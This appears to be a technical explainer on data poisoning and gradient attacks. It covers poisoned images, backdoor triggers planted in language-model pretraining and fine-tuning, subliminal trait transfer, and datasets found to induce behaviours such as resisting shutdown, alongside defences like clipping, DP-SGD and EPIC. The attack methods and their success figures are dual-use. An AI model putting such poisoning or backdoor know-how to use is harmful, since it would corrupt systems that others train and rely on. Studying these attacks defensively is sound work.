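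The theorem doesn't cover gradients that never converge, such as those meant to make training diverge. It also doesn't cover whole neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions, so even unlimited data can't determine a single set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues say it essentially applies to the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed. The attacker must then find inputs that those fixed layers turn into the required features.

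### Turning malicious gradients into images

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* compares the two attacks experimentally on whole networks. For a fair comparison, both attackers see the network's parameters at every training step and add to the victim's batch, one adding gradients and the other images. Neither sees the clean samples in the batch, but both have a separate set of similar samples. The victim trains a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, and the researchers ran each setting four times.

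The comparison starts from three gradient attacks. One reverses the average gradient, and another makes it perpendicular to the clean gradient, so that training stalls. The third, called Little is Enough, starts from the average clean gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's standard deviation across samples. The shift is meant to look like ordinary variation.

To turn an attack into poisoned data, the attacker computes the malicious gradient and then adjusts the pixels of some images until their gradients closely match it. Researchers developed this technique, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's private images from the gradients they send in federated learning. A solution always exists in that case because a real image produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient doesn't come from an image, so there may be no solution.

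In every test with plain averaging, gradients sent directly lowered the best validation accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. A share of 1% was enough, whether the victim used stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

The results with images depended on the optimiser and the attack. With stochastic gradient descent and a poison share of 1%, images imitating the Little is Enough attack made three of the four runs diverge, although every image had valid pixel values. Images imitating the other two attacks at most slowed training slightly. The poison gradient must be more than 99 times as long as the clean one to reverse the average gradient at this share. A dishonest worker can send such a gradient directly, but a poisoner has to find images that produce it.

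Adam victims kept learning, only more slowly. The table gives the best validation accuracy and the epoch at which the network reached it.

| Poison share | Reversed gradient | Right-angle gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

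The researchers attribute this to Adam's rescaling of gradients, which keeps training from diverging abruptly. But gradients sent directly still reduced Adam victims to chance, so the rescaling protects a victim only when the attacker is also limited to gradients that images can produce. Images imitating the reversed and right-angle gradients did ruin a small vision transformer, a different kind of image network that was also trained with Adam, but only when poison made up a larger share of the data.

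The attack did the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when they had to form a valid image, and the least when each poison had to stay close to a real picture. The paper defines "close" as a difference of at most 32 brightness levels, added up over all 3,072 values in the image. Taken literally, this is far stricter than the 8 or 16 levels per value that Geiping and colleagues allowed.

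These attackers are much more powerful than someone who puts pictures on a website, because they read the victim's parameters thousands of times and place new poisons in every batch. The published version of *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* calls this threat model impractical for now. Gradient cancelling and the metagradient attack, which choose the poisoned data before training, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 far above chance even with slightly larger shares of poison. The networks differed, but the large gap suggests that an attacker who wants to ruin a model does much less damage when they can act only once.

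### Servers that filter gradients

A server can replace the average with a rule that gives less weight to unusual gradients. The researchers tested one called Multi-Krum, which adds up each gradient's squared distances to its nearest neighbours, discards the gradients with the largest totals, and averages the rest. They set it to tolerate a poison share of 10% and trained the model with stochastic gradient descent.

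| Attack | Poison share | Best accuracy under direct gradients | Poisoned images that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | 1% | 65.1% | 0% |
| Reversed gradient | 5% | 63.2% | 0.02% |
| Reversed gradient | 20% | 10.1% | 91% |
| Little is Enough | 1% | 41.7% | 92% |
| Little is Enough | 5% | 15.0% | 91% |
| Little is Enough | 20% | 9.9% | 87% |

Multi-Krum protected the model against reversed gradients at shares of 1% and 5%, but at 10%, the share it was set to tolerate, they cut accuracy to 33.7%. The Little is Enough attack passed its filter even at the lower shares, whether sent as gradients or as images. At a 5% share, the images also reduced accuracy drastically. But passing the filter doesn't guarantee damage, because a gradient that resembles the clean ones may do little harm.

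An attacker who can change only labels can sometimes do comparable damage. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the attacker also sees the model and chooses which labels to change at every round. Changing an image's label adds its features to one class's row of the last-layer gradient and subtracts them from another's. The attacker calculates which changes would push the gradient furthest in the direction opposite to the clean one and makes as many as the budget allows. For a single-layer classifier with plain gradient averaging, this is provably the best choice for that step.

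El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested the label attack on two-layer networks whose server took the median of each gradient entry, or dropped the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. The attack did nearly as much damage as Little is Enough at the same share of corruption. The comparison may make the label attack look stronger than it is, because its share counts only the labels changed, which the attacker can pick from a larger set. Their version of Little is Enough also used a fixed shift instead of searching for the most harmful one.

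Robust rules can be worse than plain averaging if the attacker can only change labels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* for workers whose data differ enough from one another. A rule that treats unusual gradients as suspect may discard those of honest workers with unusual data. That loss is worth accepting when one dishonest worker could otherwise set the average to any value, but not when the attacker's gradients have to come from real inputs.

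In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) compare poisoned data with arbitrary gradients under a rule that keeps the most mutually consistent gradients. They examine how well the model does on new data by asking how much its loss can change when one honest sample changes. Earlier work had looked at the honest workers' training loss and found similar guarantees for both attacks. With f dishonest workers out of n, poisoned data can add an amount proportional to f/(n − f) to the change in loss. If at least a third of the workers are dishonest, arbitrary gradients can add at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). For 7 dishonest workers out of 15, these expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6, before constant factors.

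Two restrictions on the poisoner account for the gap. Gradients from poisoned data obey the same limits on length and smoothness as honest ones, and the poisoner must choose the data before training. A dishonest worker who sends gradients directly can watch the others' messages and change behaviour when one honest sample changes. The proof uses an artificial loss with a single parameter, and it doesn't establish a gap of this size when fewer than a third of the workers are dishonest. In simulations with 15 workers, arbitrary gradients did more harm than poisoned data even below that threshold.

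### Poisoning a stream of data

Some systems keep training on new data as they arrive, such as users' feedback. An attacker who can observe the model may then adapt each batch of poisons to its current state. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to make accuracy collapse suddenly. For many steps, the poisoned batches keep accuracy roughly steady, so monitoring it doesn't reveal the attack. Meanwhile, they move the parameters to a point where the gradient of a later batch opposes the gradient of the validation loss. A training step on that later batch then raises the validation loss, even if the batch is clean.

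The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs before the attack. When they changed each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. After the preparatory phase, one batch lowered it by 8.9 points, from 80.0% to 71.1%. The paper also reports a drop of 11.1 points, but in that test the researchers raised the optimiser's momentum during the preparation, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do.

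The paper's main result, a drop from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step, comes from simulated federated learning in which the attacker altered gradients directly and the server limited their length. Both this attacker and the one who poisoned data could adapt to the model as it trained, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the data poisoner having to work through slightly altered images.

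### Control of the loss compared with control of the data

For other goals, being limited to supplying data may reduce an attacker's success much less. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* compares two attackers who want a language model to leak someone else's private record. The attacker who could change the loss that the victim minimises extracted up to 100% of the targeted secrets, while the one who could only supply data extracted up to 86%. For models that process images as well as text, the figures were up to 90% and 83%. These are best results, so the differences between them show only roughly how much controlling the loss helps.

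The data attacker in this study never had access to the victim's parameters and prepared the poisons before training, on a surrogate with the same architecture. So little access was probably enough because of the attacker's goal. A model can leak one record and still perform well on its ordinary task, so training on the clean data does little to counteract the poisons, as with a backdoor.

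## Poisoned text and language models

An attacker who poisons images can brighten a pixel slightly and see how the gradient changes. A language model reads text as tokens, and an attacker can only replace one token with another, with no intermediate steps. Derivatives can suggest promising replacements, but they describe the effects of small changes, and replacing a token is not a small change. Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows more than 10^1,200 different texts of 256 tokens.

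Other features of text help the attacker. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss on a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

−Σ log p(xₜ | the tokens before xₜ)

so the gradient is also a sum, with one term for each predicted token. A picture usually has one label, while a document of 1,000 tokens has nearly 1,000. The last-layer formula given earlier applies to each term, with the whole vocabulary as the classes, so a token that the model already expects adds very little and a surprising one adds a lot.

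A language model's training labels are the next tokens in the text, so whoever writes the text also writes the labels. Unlike the luggage attacker, the author of a web page can write a question followed by the answer they want a model to give. This poison has the gradient the attacker wants without a surrogate or optimisation, but anyone who reads it can see the intended behaviour.

### A near-constant number of documents

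Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used poisons of this plain kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The poisons were meant to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget well. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

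An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack showed no clear loss of effect on the largest model, although the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller.

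"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the test was coarse. The minimum number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250, so it could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without the test detecting it.

### Why the share matters so little

The split of each step into clean and poisoned parts seems to suggest that a smaller λ means a weaker attack. But a larger dataset also means more steps. Suppose the victim goes once through N documents, n of them poisoned, in batches of B. There are N/B steps, and the average poison share is n/N. If the poison gradient stayed the same throughout, the poisons would move the parameters by a total of

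−η · (N/B) · (n/N) · g_poison = −η · (n/B) · g_poison

The number of times poisons enter the victim's gradients in one pass over the data doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For example, an attacker might insert 250 poisons into a dataset that the victim trains on in batches of 1,000 documents. With a million documents, the victim takes 1,000 steps, and the average poison share of a batch is 0.025%. With 20 million documents, the share is a twentieth as large, but the victim takes 20 times as many steps. In either case, about 250 batches contain a poison, and the poison has a weight of one in a thousand in its batch.

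The break-even poison ratio given earlier still applies, but it depends on how strongly the clean gradient opposes the attacker. If the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, few clean samples activate the same features. The clean gradient then has little effect on what the model writes after the trigger, so the break-even ratio is close to zero. For the same reason, the clean loss has little curvature in the direction the poisons move the model, so later clean steps barely shrink the displacement.

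The random tokens are also effective, even though much of their gradient cancels because they push the model toward different next tokens. The remaining gradient pushes the model to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary after the trigger, which is enough to produce gibberish.

On this account, the number of poisons needed should depend on the learning rate and batch size. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number rose as predicted, but by a factor of 4.5 rather than 16, so the assumption of a fixed poison gradient is too simple.

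Larger models usually train with larger batches and lower learning rates, which according to the formula should make them harder to poison. But Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn more from each example. The two effects may roughly offset each other, in which case it is partly a coincidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes. Training a model of the same size on half or twice the usual data is a cleaner test of dilution, and it gave similar results.

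Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that switched to German after a trigger. When poisons made up more of each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them in total. This conflicts with the formula, which implies that it shouldn't matter whether poisons share a batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. An optimiser that rescales gradients, as Adam does, could have the same effect, because a batch with five times as much poison then moves the model less than five times as far. Neither the number of poisoned steps nor the number of poisoned samples is enough by itself to predict success. In another test, four batches made entirely of poison were sufficient, which is only four steps but about 4,100 samples.

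Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with all the poisons at the start, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Poisons at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant. If the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisons at the end had little effect, as expected from the formula.

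In the Llama experiments, the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisons needed hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, but only the harmless, largely unrelated data grew. The researchers also included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and always matched their number to the number of poisons. These are the clean samples most likely to oppose the poisons, so the experiments don't show what happens when the opposing data grow with the dataset.

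Souly and colleagues greatly weakened the backdoor in the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo by further training it on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers, which directly oppose the backdoor behaviour. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full process that turns a model into a commercial assistant. Because opposing data can weaken a backdoor, the constant number of poisoned documents should hold best for rare triggers. An attacker who wants to change a model's answer to a common question has to compete with every clean document that answers it, so the share of poisoned documents should matter again.

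### Changing the answer or changing its weight

If the number of poisons doesn't fully determine their effect, their content must matter too. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changing a training sample's weight with changing its content. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions and responses, and measured how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions.

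One study used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the training samples. In some runs it doubled the weight of these samples or deleted them. In others it kept their instructions but replaced the responses with either refusals or answers. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

Rewriting the selected samples made the models refuse more or less often, as intended, and had a stronger effect than rewriting random samples. Doubling or deleting the same samples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and using other weights didn't help. This seems odd at first, because influence functions estimate the effect of changing a sample's weight, which is what doubling or deleting it does.

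A plausible explanation is that the gradient of the last layer is the error (prediction minus label) times the features. An influential sample is likely to share features with the unanswerable questions. If the model already fits the sample's response, the error is small, so duplicating the sample changes little. Replacing the response can make the error large and reverse its direction without changing the instruction's features. An attacker who can edit responses therefore has much more power than one who can only copy or remove samples.

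### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A poison's gradient can help the attacker even if the poison's text is unrelated to the attacker's aim. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone, and the student came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also appears with code and written reasoning, and that it occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

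Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes a small gradient step that lowers some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's step can't raise that loss, to first order.

The reasoning is short when the student minimises squared error. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, for the student's inputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, and the student's step is

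η · Jᵀ(Jδ)

The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's step δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless Jδ is zero, in which case the outputs contain no information about the teacher's step.

A model with two parameters and output w · x shows why the shared start matters. The teacher moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), and the student learns to match the teacher's output of 0.1 on the input (1, 0). A student that starts at (0, 0) increases its first parameter, as the teacher did, but one that starts at (1, 0) has an output of 1, so it decreases that parameter instead.

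The theorem covers only one training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits with the first ten outputs, and the student learns to imitate only the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out, the student never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

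Over 100 runs, the students still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, when guessing would give about 10%. The cosine between the imitation gradient and the gradient of the digit task averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. Two random directions in a space of about 270,000 parameters typically have a cosine of around 0.002, negative as often as positive. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the students imitated the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so almost everything they had learned about digits came from this very small alignment, repeated over about 300 steps.

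How much of the poisoning a student picks up from its teacher's outputs depends on the network. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher on pictures of digits and clothing, then poisoned it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the teacher from before the poisoning and learned to imitate only its digit outputs on pictures of digits. A narrow, ordinary network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, wider ones picked up less, and convolutional networks picked up almost none.

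The effect is more fragile in language models than the theorem might suggest. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on the teacher's numbers had a small, consistent component towards the trait, but plain stochastic gradient descent did not turn it into a preference. A few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates, whereas Adam scaled their updates down. Their students also acquired the trait only when trained with LoRA, not when every parameter was free to change. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

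Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no effect with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the effect was strongest when the added matrices were of intermediate size. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that even shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

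To use this route, a poisoner would thus need to know which model the victim will fine-tune, and success would depend on the victim's method and prompt. The route is of little use to someone who publishes web pages and hopes that a developer will include them in pretraining, because pretraining starts from random parameters.

### Indirect poisoning of pretraining

An attacker doesn't need the shared start if they search for texts whose gradients align with the gradient they want, as gradient matching does with pictures. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a harmless purpose, to let a dataset's owner find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and plants other texts that teach the model to connect the two. The secret itself never appears in the training data.

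Tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted smoothly, so Bouaziz and colleagues let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search. They adjusted the weights, then drew actual tokens at the end. They then trained new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from other random starting points, with poisons making up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

The test checked whether the secret tokens were among a model's 20 most probable predictions. For the largest model, the chance of so many matches without the poisoned data was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This is very strong evidence that the model had trained on the data, but a weaker result than making the model write the secret, because a token can be among the 20 most probable and still rarely be generated.

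The poisons also worked across model sizes, and the larger the model used to make them, the better they worked on the smallest victim. But all the models shared a tokeniser and the same general design, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't know whether the method works when these differ. Planting the secret directly was more effective. The indirect poisons hid the behaviour, but they were easy to spot because they read as nonsense, and a standard quality filter rated every one of them as low quality.

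### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Readable text can have unexpected effects too, sometimes without an attacker. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and another of outdated bird names that led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues automated the search for more.

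Their programs looked for small sets of prompts and responses that read like normal training data but induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting being shut down. One of the four search methods rewards a text generator for examples that would make the behaviour more likely after a single training step, which is a measure of gradient alignment. The search produced 6,575 datasets. Many of them also affected models from other families and models of different sizes from the small one used in the search.

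People found the effects hard to predict. Machine-learning researchers who looked at 64 of the datasets predicted an induced behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86% of trials, so the text contained clues that the researchers missed.

These results are weaker evidence of how strong such an attack would be. Each dataset has about 150 examples, and the model trains on nothing else, so no clean data counteract their effect. A dataset counts as successful if the behaviour rises clearly above its usual rate, even if it remains rare. The final check used a new judge but the same recorded answers, so some of the weaker effects may be due to luck.

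### A Wikipedia editing campaign

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied text that real people had published to change what readers learn about a subject. A group of volunteers had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The edits followed Wikipedia's rules, so they aren't poison, but they reach a model in the same way as poisoned text.

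The researchers first compared gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired 36 of the edited sections with other sections from the same pages and ranked all 72 by how well their gradients aligned with those of various questions. Edited sections made up 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions about the same companies and people, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

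A second test used a model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 118 edited sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. Each text's influence was then traced back through the training run. In each of five random data orders, the ten most influential texts for animal welfare questions were all edited sections. Fine-tuning on the edited sections alone lowered the model's perplexity on animal welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4.

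These tests show that text about animal welfare mainly affects predictions about animal welfare. They don't distinguish the effect of the volunteers' edits from that of other text on the subject, as the researchers acknowledge. They also measure how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells its users. The paper's summary calls the text in the perplexity test "held-out", but according to its description of the method, each model predicts the same two sets of text used for training, so part of the improvement may be memorisation.

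Brazilek and colleagues also claim that the edits have already shaped the leading commercial models. They estimate that the effect there is only two to five times weaker than in their experiments, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and news reports repeat the same facts. But the edited sections made up half of the data in the influence test and are a tiny part of any pretraining dataset. News reports on the same facts would also reduce the edits' effect, since a sample matters less when many similar ones follow it. The researchers disclose that they work with animal welfare organisations, and one of them belongs to the group that made the edits. A direct test would pretrain the same model twice, with and without the 125 edits, and compare its answers.

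## Defences that limit or inspect gradients

The victim computes every poison's gradient before that poison can change the model, using the model's actual parameters, which the attacker could only approximate with a surrogate. At that point the victim can shorten the gradient, add noise to it, compare it with others or discard it. But the victim doesn't know the attacker's loss, including which input the attacker is targeting, so it can't calculate how closely a training example's gradient aligns with the gradient of that loss. It has to look for indirect signs, such as a gradient's length or its distance from other gradients.

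### Clipping

To clip a sample gradient g, the victim picks a length C and shortens any longer gradient to C without changing its direction:

clipped gradient = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Suppose a batch of B samples contains k poisons. Each clipped poison gradient has length at most C, so their sum has length at most kC, and reaches it only if they all point the same way. The victim divides the sum by B and multiplies it by the learning rate η. In one step of plain stochastic gradient descent, the poisons therefore move the parameters by at most

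ηkC / B

whatever their pixels or labels. With η = 0.1, C = 1 and B = 128, a single poison moves them by less than 0.001. The limit is much looser over a whole run. An attacker with 500 poisons and a victim who trains for 40 epochs gets 20,000 such pushes, and the poisons also change the clean gradients that the victim computes later.

In the earlier logistic regression example, the clean gradient had length 0.238 and the poison gradient had length 1. Clipping at C = 0.25 leaves the clean gradient unchanged and shortens the poison gradient to 0.25, which raises the break-even poison share from 19% to about 49%. Clipping below 0.238 would shorten both to the same length and raise the share only slightly, to 50%. Once the lengths are equal, only the number of samples and the directions of their gradients matter.

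Clipping helps here because gradients from the clean data counteract those from the poisoned data. If the clean gradients have little counteracting effect, as with a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data, clipping may only increase the number of training steps the poison needs to have the same effect.

The bound also depends on how the victim trains. Many victims clip only the average gradient of the batch, which shrinks the clean and poisoned parts by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. Momentum can multiply a gradient's total effect by 1/(1 − μ). The bound does not hold with Adam, which rescales the gradients, so halving them all hardly changes its steps.

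### Adding noise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) clips each sample's gradient, sums the clipped gradients over the batch, adds random noise, and divides by B. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Researchers designed the method to stop a model from revealing whether a person's record was in its training data.

With clipping norm C and batch size B, one poison pushes the parameters by at most C/B per step, before multiplying by the learning rate. The noise along the same direction has standard deviation σC/B, so with σ = 1 the poison's push is no larger than a typical random one. Over many steps, random pushes partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A victim who trains on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 15,600 steps, so the noise in any one direction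 adds up to about 125 typical pushes. A lone poison, used once per epoch, contributes at most 40. If 500 poisons all push the same way, they contribute up to 20,000, far more than the noise. This calculation leaves out how later steps shrink or enlarge earlier displacements, but it shows why noise protects much better against one poison than against many.

The formal guarantee also weakens as the number of poisons grows, for a similar reason. Training is differentially private if changing one sample can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor F, apart from a small extra allowance. One such outcome is a model that passes the attacker's bag. An attacker who poisons k samples makes k such changes, each of which can multiply the probability by up to F, so together they can multiply it by at most F to the power k. If F = 2 and the bag would pass 1% of the time without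 poisoning, one poison can raise this to at most 2% and five to 32%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee covers every possible poison, however well designed, but it usually gives no useful limit against an attacker with hundreds of them.

### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues found that poison gradients tend to be longer than clean ones, and that they point in different directions. They proposed gradient shaping as a defence, meaning any method that reduces both differences, and tested the idea with DP-SGD. DP-SGD's clipping reduces only the difference in length. Its noise makes the poison gradients' directions less consistent, but doesn't turn them towards the clean gradients.

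Gradient clipping, with or without added noise, worked best against single poisons. The tests used feature collision against victims who were retraining an already trained model, with up to 100 candidate poisons for each of 100 targets. An attack counted as successful if any candidate fooled the model at any epoch, so the success rates are high by design. For logistic regression on shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its original accuracy. A setting with noise gave about the same success rate and lost 15% of the accuracy. In one run on the shopping records, the poison gradient averaged 7.46 times the length of the clean gradient when the defence was off and 1.14 times when it was on.

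Several poisons aimed at the same target overcame clipping. On the shopping records, the attack still succeeded at least about 95% of the time at every clip length, although shorter clip lengths raised the average number of poisons it needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Enough noise cut the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the model's accuracy by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues point out that the noise stays the same size throughout training while the clean gradients shrink, so it increasingly outweighs them. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, which would give up the formal privacy guarantee.

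Hong and colleagues also tested attacks on overall accuracy, with 40 poisons for every 100 clean pictures of dresses and coats. When the poisons were pictures with flipped labels, clipping cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack, and one clip length raised the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. The stronger attack used 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Clipping limits each copy's gradient, but identical gradients add up without cancelling. The victim also trained with Adam, so the bound for plain gradient descent didn't apply. They call these poisons unrealistic, and a victim who removed duplicates would be left with only three.

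### The cost in accuracy

Geiping and colleagues found that differentially private training lowered the success of gradient matching below 15% only when it also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues later reported similar figures for short training runs. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 8. In 40-epoch runs, DP-SGD cut the attack's success from 25% to 2%, but it also cut accuracy from 92.5% to 70.3%. In 200-epoch runs, it cut success from 45% to 2% and accuracy by 14 points.

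The amount of noise helps explain this loss of accuracy. With σ = 1, batches of 128 and 11 million parameters, the noise has a length of about 26C, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C. The network can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, but it learns less precisely.

### Removing isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues' own defence, EPIC, removes suspicious samples instead of weakening every gradient. It relies on the gradients of the few effective poisons becoming unlike one another and unlike those of other images with the same label. The victim proceeds as follows:

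1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Within each class, choose a set of representative samples, called medoids, so that every sample's gradient is as close as possible to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
3. Assign every sample to its nearest medoid.
4. Drop each medoid to which no other sample belongs.
5. Train on the rest for a few epochs, then repeat from step 2.

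Comparing full gradients would be slow, so the victim compares only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. By the chain rule, this is Wᵀ(p − y), the prediction error passed back through the last layer's weights. Two samples with the same label therefore differ in this gradient only if the network gives them different probabilities. Yang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a result that this quantity captures most of the variation in gradient length. The comparison can still miss a poison with ordinary predicted probabilities but an unusual gradient in the earlier layers.

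The table gives their results against gradient matching after 200 epochs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are older filters that look for unusual features.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
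| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC also lowered the success rate of Souri and colleagues' backdoor attack from 79% to 12%, but reduced accuracy by six points. Removing samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence worked less well, because it discarded more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

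Yang and colleagues also prove that training with EPIC keeps the training loss close to what the full dataset would give, provided the dropped samples change the gradient only slightly. The theorem does not cover test accuracy or whether the attack fails.

Later tests found greater drawbacks. When *SAGE* reran EPIC against gradient matching, EPIC discarded about 40% of CIFAR-10 but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. At ε = 8, this raised the poison share of the remaining data from 1% to about 1.4%, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%. Randomly deleting the same amount of data should not have had that effect, since Geiping and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet survived the random removal of half the data. The result fits the claim that only a few poisons matter, although the experiment didn't test whether EPIC had removed those few.

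De Gaspari and colleagues tested EPIC on victims who trained only a final layer on about 50 images per class. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% with 10% or 20% medoids, and to 33% or less with 30%. Yang and colleagues had seen no loss of accuracy when training only the final layer, but they had used all of CIFAR-10, including the images on which the network had learned its features. Losing many images does more harm when the victim has only 500.

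### Filtering by features

A victim can also look for poisons before computing any training gradients, by passing the data through a pretrained network. De Gaspari and colleagues record the mean and variance of each image's activations at every batch normalisation layer of such a network. They calculate the same statistics for each class and remove any image that is closer to another class than to its own. Poisons from three attacks, including gradient matching, tended to resemble the class of the image the attacker wanted to misclassify. Of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, under 4% on average still succeeded with this one, and accuracy hardly changed. The method needs a pretrained network, so it doesn't yet work for training from scratch.

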